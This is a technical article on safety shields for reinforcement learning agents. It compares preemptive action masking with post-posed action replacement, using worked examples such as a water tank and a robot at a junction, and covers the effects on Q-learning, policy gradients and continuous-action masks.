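# Preemptive and post-posed shields for reinforcement learning agents

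## What a shield computes and where it can be placed

A shield keeps a reinforcement learning agent from taking unsafe actions. Engineers compute it in advance from a statement of what must never happen and a rough model of the agent's environment, then place it at one of two points in the loop through which the agent acts and learns. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of currently safe actions before the agent chooses one. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if that action is unsafe, sends a safe one to the environment instead.

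Shields are needed because a reinforcement learning agent has to explore to find out what its actions do, and some of these trials can cause harm (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Designers can penalise unsafe actions during training, but the agent may still pick one, even after it has finished exploring and acts on its best knowledge. A shield blocks unsafe actions both during and after training.

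### The learning loop

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the standard setting, in which an agent makes decisions and the environment is everything else. At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. Its goal is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards. Usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

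An agent chooses actions using a policy, which maps each state to an action or, if the policy is stochastic, to a probability for every action. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines the Q-value of an action in a given state as the expected return from taking that action and following the policy from then on. Many learning algorithms estimate Q-values and shift the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates.

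If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the system is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if someone opened a valve a second ago and it must not close yet, the water level alone is not a sufficient state.

### From a safety specification to a permitted set

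That valve comes from the running example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which introduced both placements. A tank holds up to 100 litres of hot water. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and the controller cannot influence how much. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in an unknown way. The agent has to find an energy-efficient way to run the valve, using only the actions "open" and "close".

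The rules about overflow, running dry and valve timing make up the safety specification. Informally, a safety specification states that something bad never happens. The exact definition is that every run that violates it has a finite beginning which no continuation could repair. "Every request gets an answer within five time units" therefore counts as a safety property, since after the fifth unit the failure is final. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" does not, because at no point is it too late. Alshiekh and colleagues write the tank's specification in linear temporal logic, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

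```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

Under the third line, if a valve is open now and closed one step later, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The fourth line sets the same rule for opening.

Computing a shield requires this specification in the form of an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run one step at a time and moves to an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. It also requires an abstract model of the environment, which can be very coarse. The tank's model covers how the level can change from one second to the next and leaves out the heater, because energy use does not affect safety. The model must include everything the real environment can do that is relevant to safety. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call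 a model that meets this condition conformant.

The specification and the model together define a game. The environment makes any move the model allows, the agent responds with an action, and the agent wins if the run never reaches the error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states. Standard algorithms solve such games by computing the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does within the model. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won for the agent, so the guarantee no longer holds from that point.

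Once W is available, the shield is easy to state. Write g for the shield's current state, l for the latest observation and δ(g, l, a) for the game state that follows action a. The permitted set is

λ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

These are the actions that keep the system inside W. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for any action outside this set, some environment fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in that environment the action would bring a non-zero chance of a violation no matter what the agent did next. So the shield forbids only actions that it could not safely allow, given the model. It may still forbid actions that would have caused no violation. In one of the tank's states, for example, closing the valve leads to failure only if the water level drops during the next second. The shield forbids closing the valve there because the model allows for that drop,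 even though the level might well hold steady.

In the tank, checking only the next state would catch problems too late, because the valve must stay open or closed for three seconds after each switch. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the level would still be safe one second later, but up to 2 litres can flow in each second and perhaps none would flow out, so the level could reach 100 litres after three seconds. The specification requires less than 100. From 93 litres, the worst case is 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed, so closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank.

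The permitted set also depends on more than the water level. Take a level of 95 litres and work through the rules for different histories of the valve:

| Valve at 95 litres | Permitted set |
|---|---|
| closed for three seconds or longer | close |
| opened one second ago | open |
| open for three seconds or longer | open, close |

In the first row, opening the valve could bring the tank to 101 litres. In the second, the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, which brings the level to at most 99 litres. In the third, another second of inflow brings it to at most 97 litres and still leaves time to close the valve. The shield therefore has to store how long the valve has held its setting. This stored information is called the shield state. A shield for a plain rule such as "never enter this cell" may need only the current state. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and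 Kueffner, 2026) works out how much memory a shield needs for a family of physical limits. A limit on speed (order 1) involves the change between two successive positions, a limit on acceleration (order 2) involves three positions, and so on. The paper proves that a shield for a limit of order k needs exactly the last k states.

Some shields use probabilities instead of the worst case. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a shield that assigns each action in each state a risk, which is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The permitted set contains the actions whose risk is at or below a threshold, which the paper's sample code sets at 0.05 over a horizon of 15 steps. Once the permitted set is known, building the shield works the same way as in the worst-case approach.

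### The two placements

The permitted set can enter the loop before the agent's choice or after it:

```
preemptive:   state → shield → permitted set → agent → action → environment
post-posed:   state → agent → proposed action → shield → executed action → environment
```

In both cases, the environment then returns a reward and a new state. The shield updates its own state using the action that reached the environment.

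With a preemptive shield, the agent chooses an action from the list λ(g, l), and the environment executes it unchanged. Suppose the tank is at 95 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. The list contains only "close", so the agent chooses it. A post-posed shield takes the agent's proposed action a as an extra input. If δ(g, l, a) lies in W, the shield passes a on unchanged. Otherwise it executes another action a′ with δ(g, l, a′) in W, chosen by a replacement rule. At 95 litres the agent may well propose "open", and the shield will execute "close" instead. A step where the executed action differs from the proposed one is called an intervention.

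Existing reinforcement learning theory can describe both arrangements. In an ordinary MDP, the available actions may differ from state to state. The textbook's example is a can-collecting robot that has no "recharge" action while its battery is full. A preemptive shield removes actions in the same way. The textbook also counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even the motors of its own arm. By that rule, a post-posed shield is part of the environment. When the agent issues "open", the environment sometimes closes the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues remark that such an agent need not know that it has a shield.

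Cano and colleagues derive preemptive and post-posed shields from the same winning strategy, the one that permits as much as possible, and conclude that the two are computationally the same. They differ once an agent has to learn with one of them in place. A one-step choice shows the differences more clearly than the tank, which is too complicated. A robot at a junction can go left, right or forward. Left is safe and earns a reward of 4, right is safe and earns 1, and forward is unsafe. The robot's current policy goes left with probability 0.2, right with 0.3 and forward with 0.5.

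The permitted set is {left, right} for both shield placements. Under a preemptive shield, the robot chooses only between those two actions. Under a post-posed shield, the robot proposes forward half the time, and each time the shield replaces it with left or right. The robot is safe in both cases, but its reward depends on how the policy's 0.5 probability of forward is redistributed between left and right, which the winning region does not determine.

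### Origins and names

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for circuit designs too complex to verify in full. It proposed attaching a small circuit that monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only if it would break one of a few critical properties. One example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A simple lookup table can enforce these two rules, but a third rule, that green may not switch from one road to the other without a phase of red for both, requires memory.

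This kind of shield must be post-posed, because the design is already finished and has no input for a list of permitted outputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents in a 2018 AAAI paper, where the shield could also be placed before the agent. The preemptive form is related to supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some of a lower-level controller's actions. Könighofer and colleagues treat shielding in general as an instance of that framework.

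The terms "preemptive" and "post-posed" are still in use, for instance in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but "pre-shield" and "post-shield" are now common. Pranger and Könighofer distribute ready-made software wrappers under those names. Other authors name the shield after what happens to the action. Krasowski and colleagues call the preemptive case action masking. The mask has a yes/no entry for every action, and some learning algorithms can receive the permitted set in this form. They call the post-posed case action replacement, or action projection if the shield picks the safe action closest to the one proposed. "Shield" without a prefix often means the post-posed kind. *RECREG* (2026), for example, uses "action replacement" and "shielding" as synonyms.

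*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses "pre-shield" for a shield that is in place from the start of learning and "post-shield" for one that engineers add only after training. This usage can mislead, because the post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues can run from the first training step. A comparison of "pre" with "post" in Brorholt's sense therefore changes both where the shield sits and whether the agent trained with it.

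## How a preemptive shield works and what it asks of the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues define a preemptive shield as a finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. One step goes like this:

1. The shield reads the label l of the environment's state. The label keeps only what matters for safety, such as the water level in the tank.
2. From l and its own current state g, the shield computes the permitted set λ(g, l), the actions that keep the system inside the winning region W, and passes it to the agent.
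3. The agent picks an action a from this set.
4. The environment executes a and returns a reward and a new state.
5. The shield moves to its own next state, δ(g, l, a).

The permitted set in step 2 cannot depend on the action, because the agent has not chosen one yet. The shield needs the action in step 5 to update its memory. Suppose the tank holds 93 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and nothing flows out.

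| Second | Level | Valve | Permitted set | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 litres | closed for three seconds or longer | open, close | open |
| 1 | 95 litres | opened one second ago | open | open |
| 2 | 97 litres | opened two seconds ago | open | open |
| 3 | 99 litres | open for three seconds | close | close |

The agent makes one real choice here, and opening the valve determines its actions for the next three steps. The list of allowed actions sometimes has only one entry, but it is never empty, because every state in W has at least one action that keeps the agent in W.

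Alshiekh and colleagues describe the environment combined with the shield as a new MDP. Its states are pairs (s, g) of an environment state and a shield state, and in each pair the learner can take only the actions the shield permits. These actions keep their original transition probabilities and rewards. The learner has to receive g as part of its state because the water level alone does not show whether the valve may close yet.

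In theory, the learner needs no other change, because the executed action is always the one it chose and the learning tuple is therefore correct. In practice, most algorithms are written for a fixed list of actions. A typical neural network has one output per action, even for actions that are unavailable in the current state. The programmer has to remove the unsafe actions inside the algorithm, and how to do this depends on how the algorithm learns.

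### Q-learning and DQN

Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and adjusts one entry after every step:

```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
                               a′
```

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. The update target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A deep Q-network (DQN) works the same way but estimates the Q-values with a neural network.

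Krasowski and colleagues use the permitted set in three parts of a DQN. When the agent explores, it samples uniformly from the permitted set. When it acts greedily, it takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value. The update target uses the maximum Q-value among only the actions permitted in the next state s′.

Programmers can easily forget to mask the maximum in the update target, because leaving it unmasked distorts the Q-values but never causes an unsafe action. Suppose the robot from the junction example must first choose between an unrewarded corridor to the junction and a side door that ends the run with a reward of 5. At the junction, left earns 4, right earns 1 and the shield forbids forward. The discount factor is 0.9, and every entry in the Q-table starts at 10.

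After some training, the entries for left and right have settled at 4 and 1. The entry for forward is still 10, since the robot has never been able to try it. The two versions of the update now value the corridor differently:

| Maximum over | Update target for the corridor | Better option according to the table |
|---|---|---|
| permitted actions | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | side door (5) |
| all actions | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | corridor (9) |

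With the unmasked maximum, the robot keeps walking down the corridor for a return of 3.6 when it could have had 5. Without a shield, Q-learning would correct this mistake, because the robot would go forward, observe the result and lower that action's Q-value. The shield blocks that move, so the wrong value is never corrected.

The size of the problem depends on the starting values. If the table had started at 0, the value of forward would never have exceeded that of left, and the unmasked maximum would have done no harm. But in a task where every reward is a penalty, even 0 is optimistic. In a DQN, the estimate for a forbidden action also drifts as the network learns about other states where the same action is safe, and no experience at the junction corrects it.

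DQN learns from stored experience, often long after the step took place, so each stored record must also include the next state's permitted actions or enough information to recompute them. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise recomputes the DQN target over valid actions only.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) gives an example of the masked update. It uses Q-learning to keep a simulated hypersonic vehicle near a cruising altitude of 35 kilometres and a speed of 2,500 metres per second. The agent has 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings. Hard limits apply to dynamic pressure, load, heating and Mach number.

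Before training, the method divides the vehicle's possible states into roughly 10,000 cells. It then deletes every cell that has no action that respects the limits and leads to a remaining cell, and repeats this until there are no more cells to delete. The actions that lead from one remaining cell to another form the mask, which leaves 1 to 20 actions per cell.

The agent uses only the actions this mask allows when it explores, chooses greedily and takes the maximum in the update. Rastgoftar masks the maximum because this "prevents optimistic value propagation through infeasible actions". Such propagation could happen in this task because every reward near the cruising point is zero or negative. If the table started at zero, the value of an action the agent could never try would stay at zero, at least as high as that of any other action.

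Rastgoftar also adds a rule for smoother flight. The agent chooses only among permitted actions close to its previous command, and widens the search if it finds none. The update still takes the maximum over all permitted actions, so it can assume a next action that the smoothing rule would exclude. This is a mild form of the same mismatch. The error should be smaller than with forbidden actions, because the agent does take these actions after other commands and can correct their values. In the one simulated flight the paper plots, the vehicle recovers from a bad flight-path angle without breaking a hard limit. The paper does not compare this with an unmasked update, so it doesn't show how much masking helps.

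### Policy gradient methods

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. To mask an action, the program replaces its logit with a huge negative number such as −10⁸ before it applies the softmax. This gives the masked policy

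```
π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s)     if a is permitted (the sum runs over permitted b)
π′(a|s) = 0                     otherwise
```

At the junction, the robot's policy assigns probabilities of 0.2 to left, 0.3 to right and 0.5 to forward. The probabilities of the permitted actions, left and right, add up to 0.5, so the mask divides each by 0.5 to get 0.4 and 0.6, and sets forward to 0. This splits forward's probability between left and right in proportion to their original probabilities. The robot's expected reward is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

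The mask also changes how the agent learns. After each action, the algorithm moves the logits along the gradient of that action's log-probability, scaled by the return. For the chosen action, this gradient is 1 minus its probability. For every other action, it is minus that action's probability. If the robot goes left, the numbers are:

| | left | right | forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
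| Probability with mask | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Forward's logit receives no gradient, so the robot learns nothing about forward at this junction, either for or against.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the policy gradient theorem still applies when the mask comes from outside the policy network. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy π′ is a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the theorem requires. The masked update is therefore the true policy gradient of π′. Their work concerns moves that break the rules of a game, but the proof does not depend on why an action is masked.

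The result holds only if the program uses the masked probabilities for the gradient as well as for sampling. Huang and Ontañón call it naive masking when a program samples from π′ but computes the gradient from the unmasked π. At the junction, the two versions give these average gradients, with each action weighted by its masked probability and its reward:

| | left | right | forward |
|---|---|---|---|
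| Masked gradient | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0 |
| Naive gradient | 1.16 | −0.06 | −1.10 |

The naive version sharply lowers the logit for "forward", even though the robot has never tried that action, only because the rewards for the other actions are positive. If all the rewards were negative, it would raise that logit.

Huang and Ontañón tested both versions in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which a worker has to collect resources. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, and averaged the results over four runs. On a 4 by 4 map, agents with correct masking needed 9% of the training time to solve the task, while agents with naive masking needed 12%. On a 24 by 24 map, agents with correct masking needed 18% and agents with naive masking needed 49%. The naive agents' policies also changed far more from one update to the next, which is a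 warning sign because PPO is designed to keep such changes small.

Even so, the agents trained with naive masking ended with about the same reward as the others on most maps, and a higher reward on the smallest. A likely reason is that PPO replaces raw rewards with an estimate of how much better an action did than the policy's average. In the junction example, subtracting the average of 2.2 from each reward changes the naive gradient to 0.72, −0.72 and 0, the same as the masked gradient. The two match only on average, and only at the start of an update with an accurate estimate, so single updates can still go wrong.

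### Checking every action

A preemptive shield must determine which actions are safe before the agent chooses. For discrete actions, this usually means running the safety check on each action in turn. Krasowski and colleagues add that the resulting set of safe actions must be large enough for the agent to learn from. If the check is so slow that the shield can verify only one or two actions per state, the agent cannot explore alternatives and will not find the best one. A post-posed shield has to check only the proposed action and have one safe replacement ready.

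Computing the answers in advance solves this for small problems. With 10,000 cells and 20 actions, Rastgoftar's mask is a table of 200,000 yes/no entries. Precomputing gets harder when an action has several parts. In µRTS, the agent picks a unit, a type of action, several directions and a target, which makes about three billion combinations on the largest map. The network chooses each part separately, so it needs only 1,188 outputs.

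Huang and Ontañón masked only two of these parts, the unit that acts and the unit it attacks. Their agents could still choose invalid combinations, such as a valid unit with a direction that made no sense for it. In a game this wastes a move, but in a shield it would leave some unsafe actions available. Masking every part separately would not fully solve the problem. If moving north is unsafe for one unit and safe for another, separate masks have to forbid north for both or allow it for both. The program can avoid this by choosing the unit first and then computing the mask for the direction.

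### A ready-made mask

The learning algorithm must also accept a mask, which standard implementations often cannot do. Pranger and Könighofer built TempestPy, a Python library that connects shields to existing training software through Gymnasium, the usual Python interface between agents and environments.

Before training, the user writes a model of the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic systems, together with the safety property. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every model state once and stores the results. The user then sets a risk threshold and writes a translation function that maps what the agent observes to a state of the model. Finally, a component called PreShieldWrapper wraps the environment. At each step, it translates the observation, looks up the risks and outputs an action mask.

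The wrapper only provides the mask, and the algorithm has to apply it. Ordinary PPO has no input for the mask. In their demonstrations, Pranger and Könighofer use MaskablePPO, a version with the masked softmax built in.

Because the thresholds are probabilistic, the agent can reach a state in which no action is safe enough. Pranger and Könighofer call such a state dangerous, and the wrapper permits the lowest-risk actions there, even though their risk exceeds the threshold. Some rule of this kind is also needed because replacing every logit with −10⁸ would make the softmax give every action the same probability, including the most dangerous one.

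The translation function must supply every variable in the model. For the water tank, that would include how long the valve has held its setting, so either the observation must contain this or the user's code must track it. For grid worlds, a companion package, MiniGridSafe, generates the PRISM model automatically and makes the translation function unnecessary. In other environments, the user must build the model. TempestPy lists all model states explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces.

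### Continuous actions

When an action is continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust, the shield has to describe a region of safe actions, and the learner has to choose only from that region. The action can take infinitely many values, so the shield can't check them one by one, and the learner has no separate logit for each value that could be replaced.

Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this when the full action range A and the permitted range P are both boxes, meaning that each has a lower and an upper limit for every component of the action. They rescale the agent's output a from one box to the other, separately for each component:

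```
ã = (a − min A) · (max P − min P) / (max A − min A) + min P
```

Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 and only values between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe. The formula compresses the whole range, so an output of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and an output of 0.2, which was already safe, becomes 0.08. The same output can therefore produce different steering in states with different safe ranges.

The method requires the two boxes to have the same centre. If that centre is 0 and the safe values run from −0.2 to 1, the largest safe box runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and the agent loses two thirds of its safe options. Boxes also fit badly when the components of an action depend on each other. A drone with two rotors climbs according to the sum of their thrusts and turns according to the difference, so the safe thrust for one rotor depends on the thrust of the other. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues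 (2024) found that their search for a safe box often had no solution in this task.

Researchers have developed three masks for convex regions. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The *ray mask* draws a line from the centre c of the permitted region through the agent's output a, and shrinks the distance from c in proportion:

```
ã = c + (distance from c to the edge of P / distance from c to the edge of A) · (a − c)
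```

Both distances are measured in the direction of a. If the safe values lie between −0.2 and 1, the centre is 0.4. An output of −0.3 becomes 0.1, while outputs above 0.4 stay unchanged because the safe range and the full action range both end at 1. The agent can therefore use the entire safe range.

The *generator mask* needs a zonotope, a region consisting of all points c + Gβ, where the point c and matrix G are fixed and the vector β has entries between −1 and 1. The agent chooses β, and the formula turns it into a safe action. This takes only one matrix multiplication, but several values of β can produce the same action, so the programmer has to change the gradient calculation. β must also have the same number of entries in every state, because the network's output has a fixed size.

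The *distributional mask* is the counterpart of the masked softmax. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the region and rescales the rest. For most regions there is no formula for sampling from the result, so the program uses a random walk, which needs more computation as the number of action components rises. On a walking robot with six action components, training with the distributional mask took about 170 times as long as plain PPO, compared with 1.6 times for the generator mask and 2.7 times for the ray mask.

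Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO's gradient is the same whether the program treats the ray mask as part of the policy or as part of the environment. An engineer can therefore put the mask behind an ordinary PPO agent without changing the algorithm, which makes it look a lot like a post-posed shield. But a post-posed shield leaves safe proposals alone and may replace many unsafe ones with the same action, whereas the ray mask can also change safe proposals and always maps different proposals to different actions.

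For the distributional mask, Stolz and colleagues sampled from the restricted distribution but ignored the rescaling when they computed the gradient, which is the continuous version of naive masking. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) tested this shortcut in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. In tasks where an agent steers around obstacles in two or three dimensions, agents with the shortcut learned little or nothing, while agents with exact or approximate values for the rescaling did learn. Results on a drone task were mixed, and the shortcut did slightly better in one setting. The paper's explanation for the failures is that the restricted policy often picks actions that were very unlikely under the original policy, so a gradient based on the original policy can be tiny or point the wrong way. The paper's method also works with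 soft actor-critic, a popular off-policy algorithm.

The need for a convex safe set remains a limitation. A car that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right has two separate ranges of safe steering angles, and any convex region that contains both also contains the angle that steers it straight into the obstacle. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that safe action sets are not convex in general, although they are under a linear approximation of the system's dynamics. To get around this, the 2025 work on truncated distributions proposes covering the safe set with several boxes, picking one at random according to its probability under the policy, and sampling an action inside it. The work gives the formulas but has not yet tested them in training.

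Some related methods mask actions without aiming for a guarantee, so their masks are not shields. *CAMEL* (2025) restricts the agent to a band around the action suggested by a policy that comes from a language model, which may speed up learning. It also lets the agent train partly without the mask in case the suggestion is poor.

No formula describes the safe region for a robot arm among obstacles, so *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by sampling. At each step, the program tries 1,024 nearby arm positions in a simulator and checks them for collisions. If too many collide, it cuts away part of the region and samples again, up to 12 times. A region that passes has, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of its volume in collision. The program then applies a ray mask, which shortens the arm's next movement to keep it within the region. If no region passes in time, a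 backup controller steers the arm towards the middle of the last candidate region.

In simulation, X-Safe changed the arm's movement in 54% of time steps. A comparison method that changes the planned movement only when it would cause a collision did so in 22%. The mask changes more movements because it shortens them whenever an obstacle limits the space ahead, even if the planned movement was safe. This slows the arm as it approaches the obstacle. The arm's policy was trained without the mask, and Beaudin and colleagues suggest training with it to recover some of the lost performance.

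## How a post-posed shield works and how it picks a replacement

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose from all of its actions and checks the choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues define its output for a shield state g, a label l and a proposed action a, with W as the winning region:

```
out(g, l, a) = a      if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W
out(g, l, a) = a′     otherwise, where δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W
```

The environment executes this output, and the shield moves to its own next state, δ(g, l, out(g, l, a)). In the water tank, a few seconds might go like this:

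| Second | Level | Valve | Proposed action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 litres | closed for three seconds or longer | open | close |
| 1 | 94 litres | closed for three seconds or longer | open | close |
| 2 | 93 litres | closed for three seconds or longer | open | open |
| 3 | 95 litres | opened one second ago | close | open |

The shield intervenes in every second except second 2, when the level has fallen to 93 litres and the valve may open.

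The shield must update its memory with the executed action. Suppose it instead recorded the proposed action, that the valve had opened at second 0. It would then permit only "open" for the next two seconds, to respect the three-second rule. If no water flowed out, the valve would actually open at second 1 with 95 litres in the tank, and the level would reach 99 litres at second 3. According to the shield's memory, the valve could now close, but it would have been open for only two seconds. Closing it would break the timing rule, and leaving it open could make the tank overflow.

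### Why the learner needs no changes

The learner sees the same full list of actions at every step, so it needs no mask in its softmax or its update target. Pranger and Könighofer provide a PostShieldWrapper that works with any learning algorithm, including ordinary PPO. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also puts its shield outside the update rule, so it does not dictate the choice of algorithm. Pranger and Könighofer warn that corrections can bias the learning signal, because the reward after a correction comes from an action the agent did not propose.

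A post-posed shield also works on a policy that has finished learning, which Alshiekh and colleagues call its big advantage. The shield needs only the action the policy chooses, whereas masking a finished policy requires access to the scores it gives each action.

The shield and the agent can use different inputs. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a DQN plays the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The network receives only images of the screen. The shield reads the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator, and changes an action only if that action would break a rule about surfacing.

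### One policy under different rules

Often several replacements are safe, and the replacement rule decides between them. Its effect on the executed actions is easy to calculate. Let u be the total probability that the agent proposes an unsafe action, and ρ(a) the probability that the rule picks a as the replacement. For every permitted action a,

```
probability of executing a = π(a) + u · ρ(a)
```

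The robot at the junction proposes left, right and forward with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so u is 0.5. With rewards of 4 for left and 1 for right, the results are:

| Treatment of forward | Left | Right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| always replace with right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| preemptive mask, for comparison | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| replace with left or right at random | 0.45 | 0.55 | 2.35 |
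| always replace with left | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The agent's policy is the same in all four rows, but the best result is almost twice the worst. All of the differences come from the steps where the robot proposes moving forward.

Random replacement beats the mask here only because the robot is still more likely to choose the worse of the two safe actions. The mask preserves the ratio between the probabilities of left and right, while random replacement moves them closer to an even split. If the robot went left with probability 0.3 and right with 0.2, it would earn 2.8 with the mask and 2.65 with random replacement.

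### A fixed fallback

The simplest rule is to execute a prepared safe action, such as braking or doing nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues' basic shield stores one arbitrary safe action for each situation. It cannot use the same action everywhere, because the tank's valve sometimes has to open and sometimes has to close. Similarly, braking is safe for a robot among fixed obstacles, but perhaps not for a car with traffic close behind.

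For more complicated systems, the fallback is usually a whole controller. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) uses one for a drone. The shield calculates every position and speed the drone could reach after the proposed action. It allows the action if none of these states touches an obstacle and the drone could return to its current state from any of them. The current state counts as safe because the shield has been running since launch. If either check fails, the fallback controller supplies the action.

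Engineers can also train the fallback. *RECREG* trains a backup policy whose only goal is to avoid violations, alongside the policy that learns the task. The shield allows a task action if it estimates that the backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards, so it can allow more actions as the backup policy improves. The method is weak at the start of training, when neither the backup policy nor the estimate is reliable.

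A fallback that ignores the task can also stop the agent from ever finishing it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in a small grid world, where new obstacles block the path a robot has learned. The shield replaces the move into the obstacle with "stop". The robot stays in the same cell, so its fixed policy keeps proposing the same move and the shield keeps replacing it. In another test, a closed gate blocks the path, and the same fallback happens to work well because the robot waits at the gate and goes through as soon as it opens.

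A fixed fallback skews exploration during training. If the fallback is braking, the agent gets a lot of experience with braking and little with other safe actions in the same situation. If the fallback at the junction is "right", the robot goes right in 80% of its visits, although it proposes that action in only 30%.

### A random permitted action

Random replacement spreads the probability of unsafe actions evenly over the permitted actions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets the same distribution of executed actions by changing the policy itself, for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Its method sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and divides the removed probability equally among the safe actions, so it never has to correct a proposed action.

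Krasowski and colleagues point out that this rule encourages exploration and discourages exploitation. At every intervention the agent takes a random safe action, even if it already knows that action is poor. This may help early in training, but it hurts later if the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions.

If the shield has the set of permitted actions, it can easily pick one at random. Otherwise it has to draw random actions and check each one until it finds a safe one, which can take a long time when safe actions are rare. If only 1% of actions are safe, there is about a 37% chance that a hundred draws will all be unsafe. The shield therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback if it reaches that limit. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Shao and colleagues that draws new actions near the unsafe proposal, executes the safe one closest to it, and uses a failsafe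 action if it finds none.

The evidence on whether random actions or fallbacks work better is limited. Krasowski and colleagues report that the fallback performed better in an energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues, but they conclude from their own experiments on balancing a pendulum and a drone that random replacement might do better. They consider the rule's importance in more complex tasks an open question.

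### The safest or most valuable action

Pranger and Könighofer's wrapper accepts any function as its replacement rule. Besides a fixed action, they suggest the permitted action with the lowest risk or the one with the highest Q-value.

The lowest-risk rule uses the risk values that a probabilistic shield has already calculated, but it can be much stricter than the shield's own threshold. Suppose that at the junction, going left has a risk of 0.04, going right has a risk of 0.01, and the threshold is 0.05. The shield permits both actions, so the robot can go left whenever it proposes to. But each time the robot proposes forward, the shield sends it right, and the expected reward is again 1.6. In a worst-case shield, every permitted action is equally safe, so the rule would need another way to break ties.

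In continuous control, the counterpart is to steer away from danger as strongly as possible. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Fisac and colleagues argue that this performs better in uncertain real-world conditions than making the smallest possible correction. A larger correction leaves a wider safety margin in case the model is wrong. Fisac and colleagues' method for finding such an action becomes infeasible for systems with more than about four state variables.

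The highest-Q rule replaces a blocked action with the permitted action that has the agent's highest Q-value. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this rule with Q-learning, where the shield can look up that action in the Q-table. When a Q-learning agent acts greedily, the result is the same as with a preemptive shield, since both execute the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

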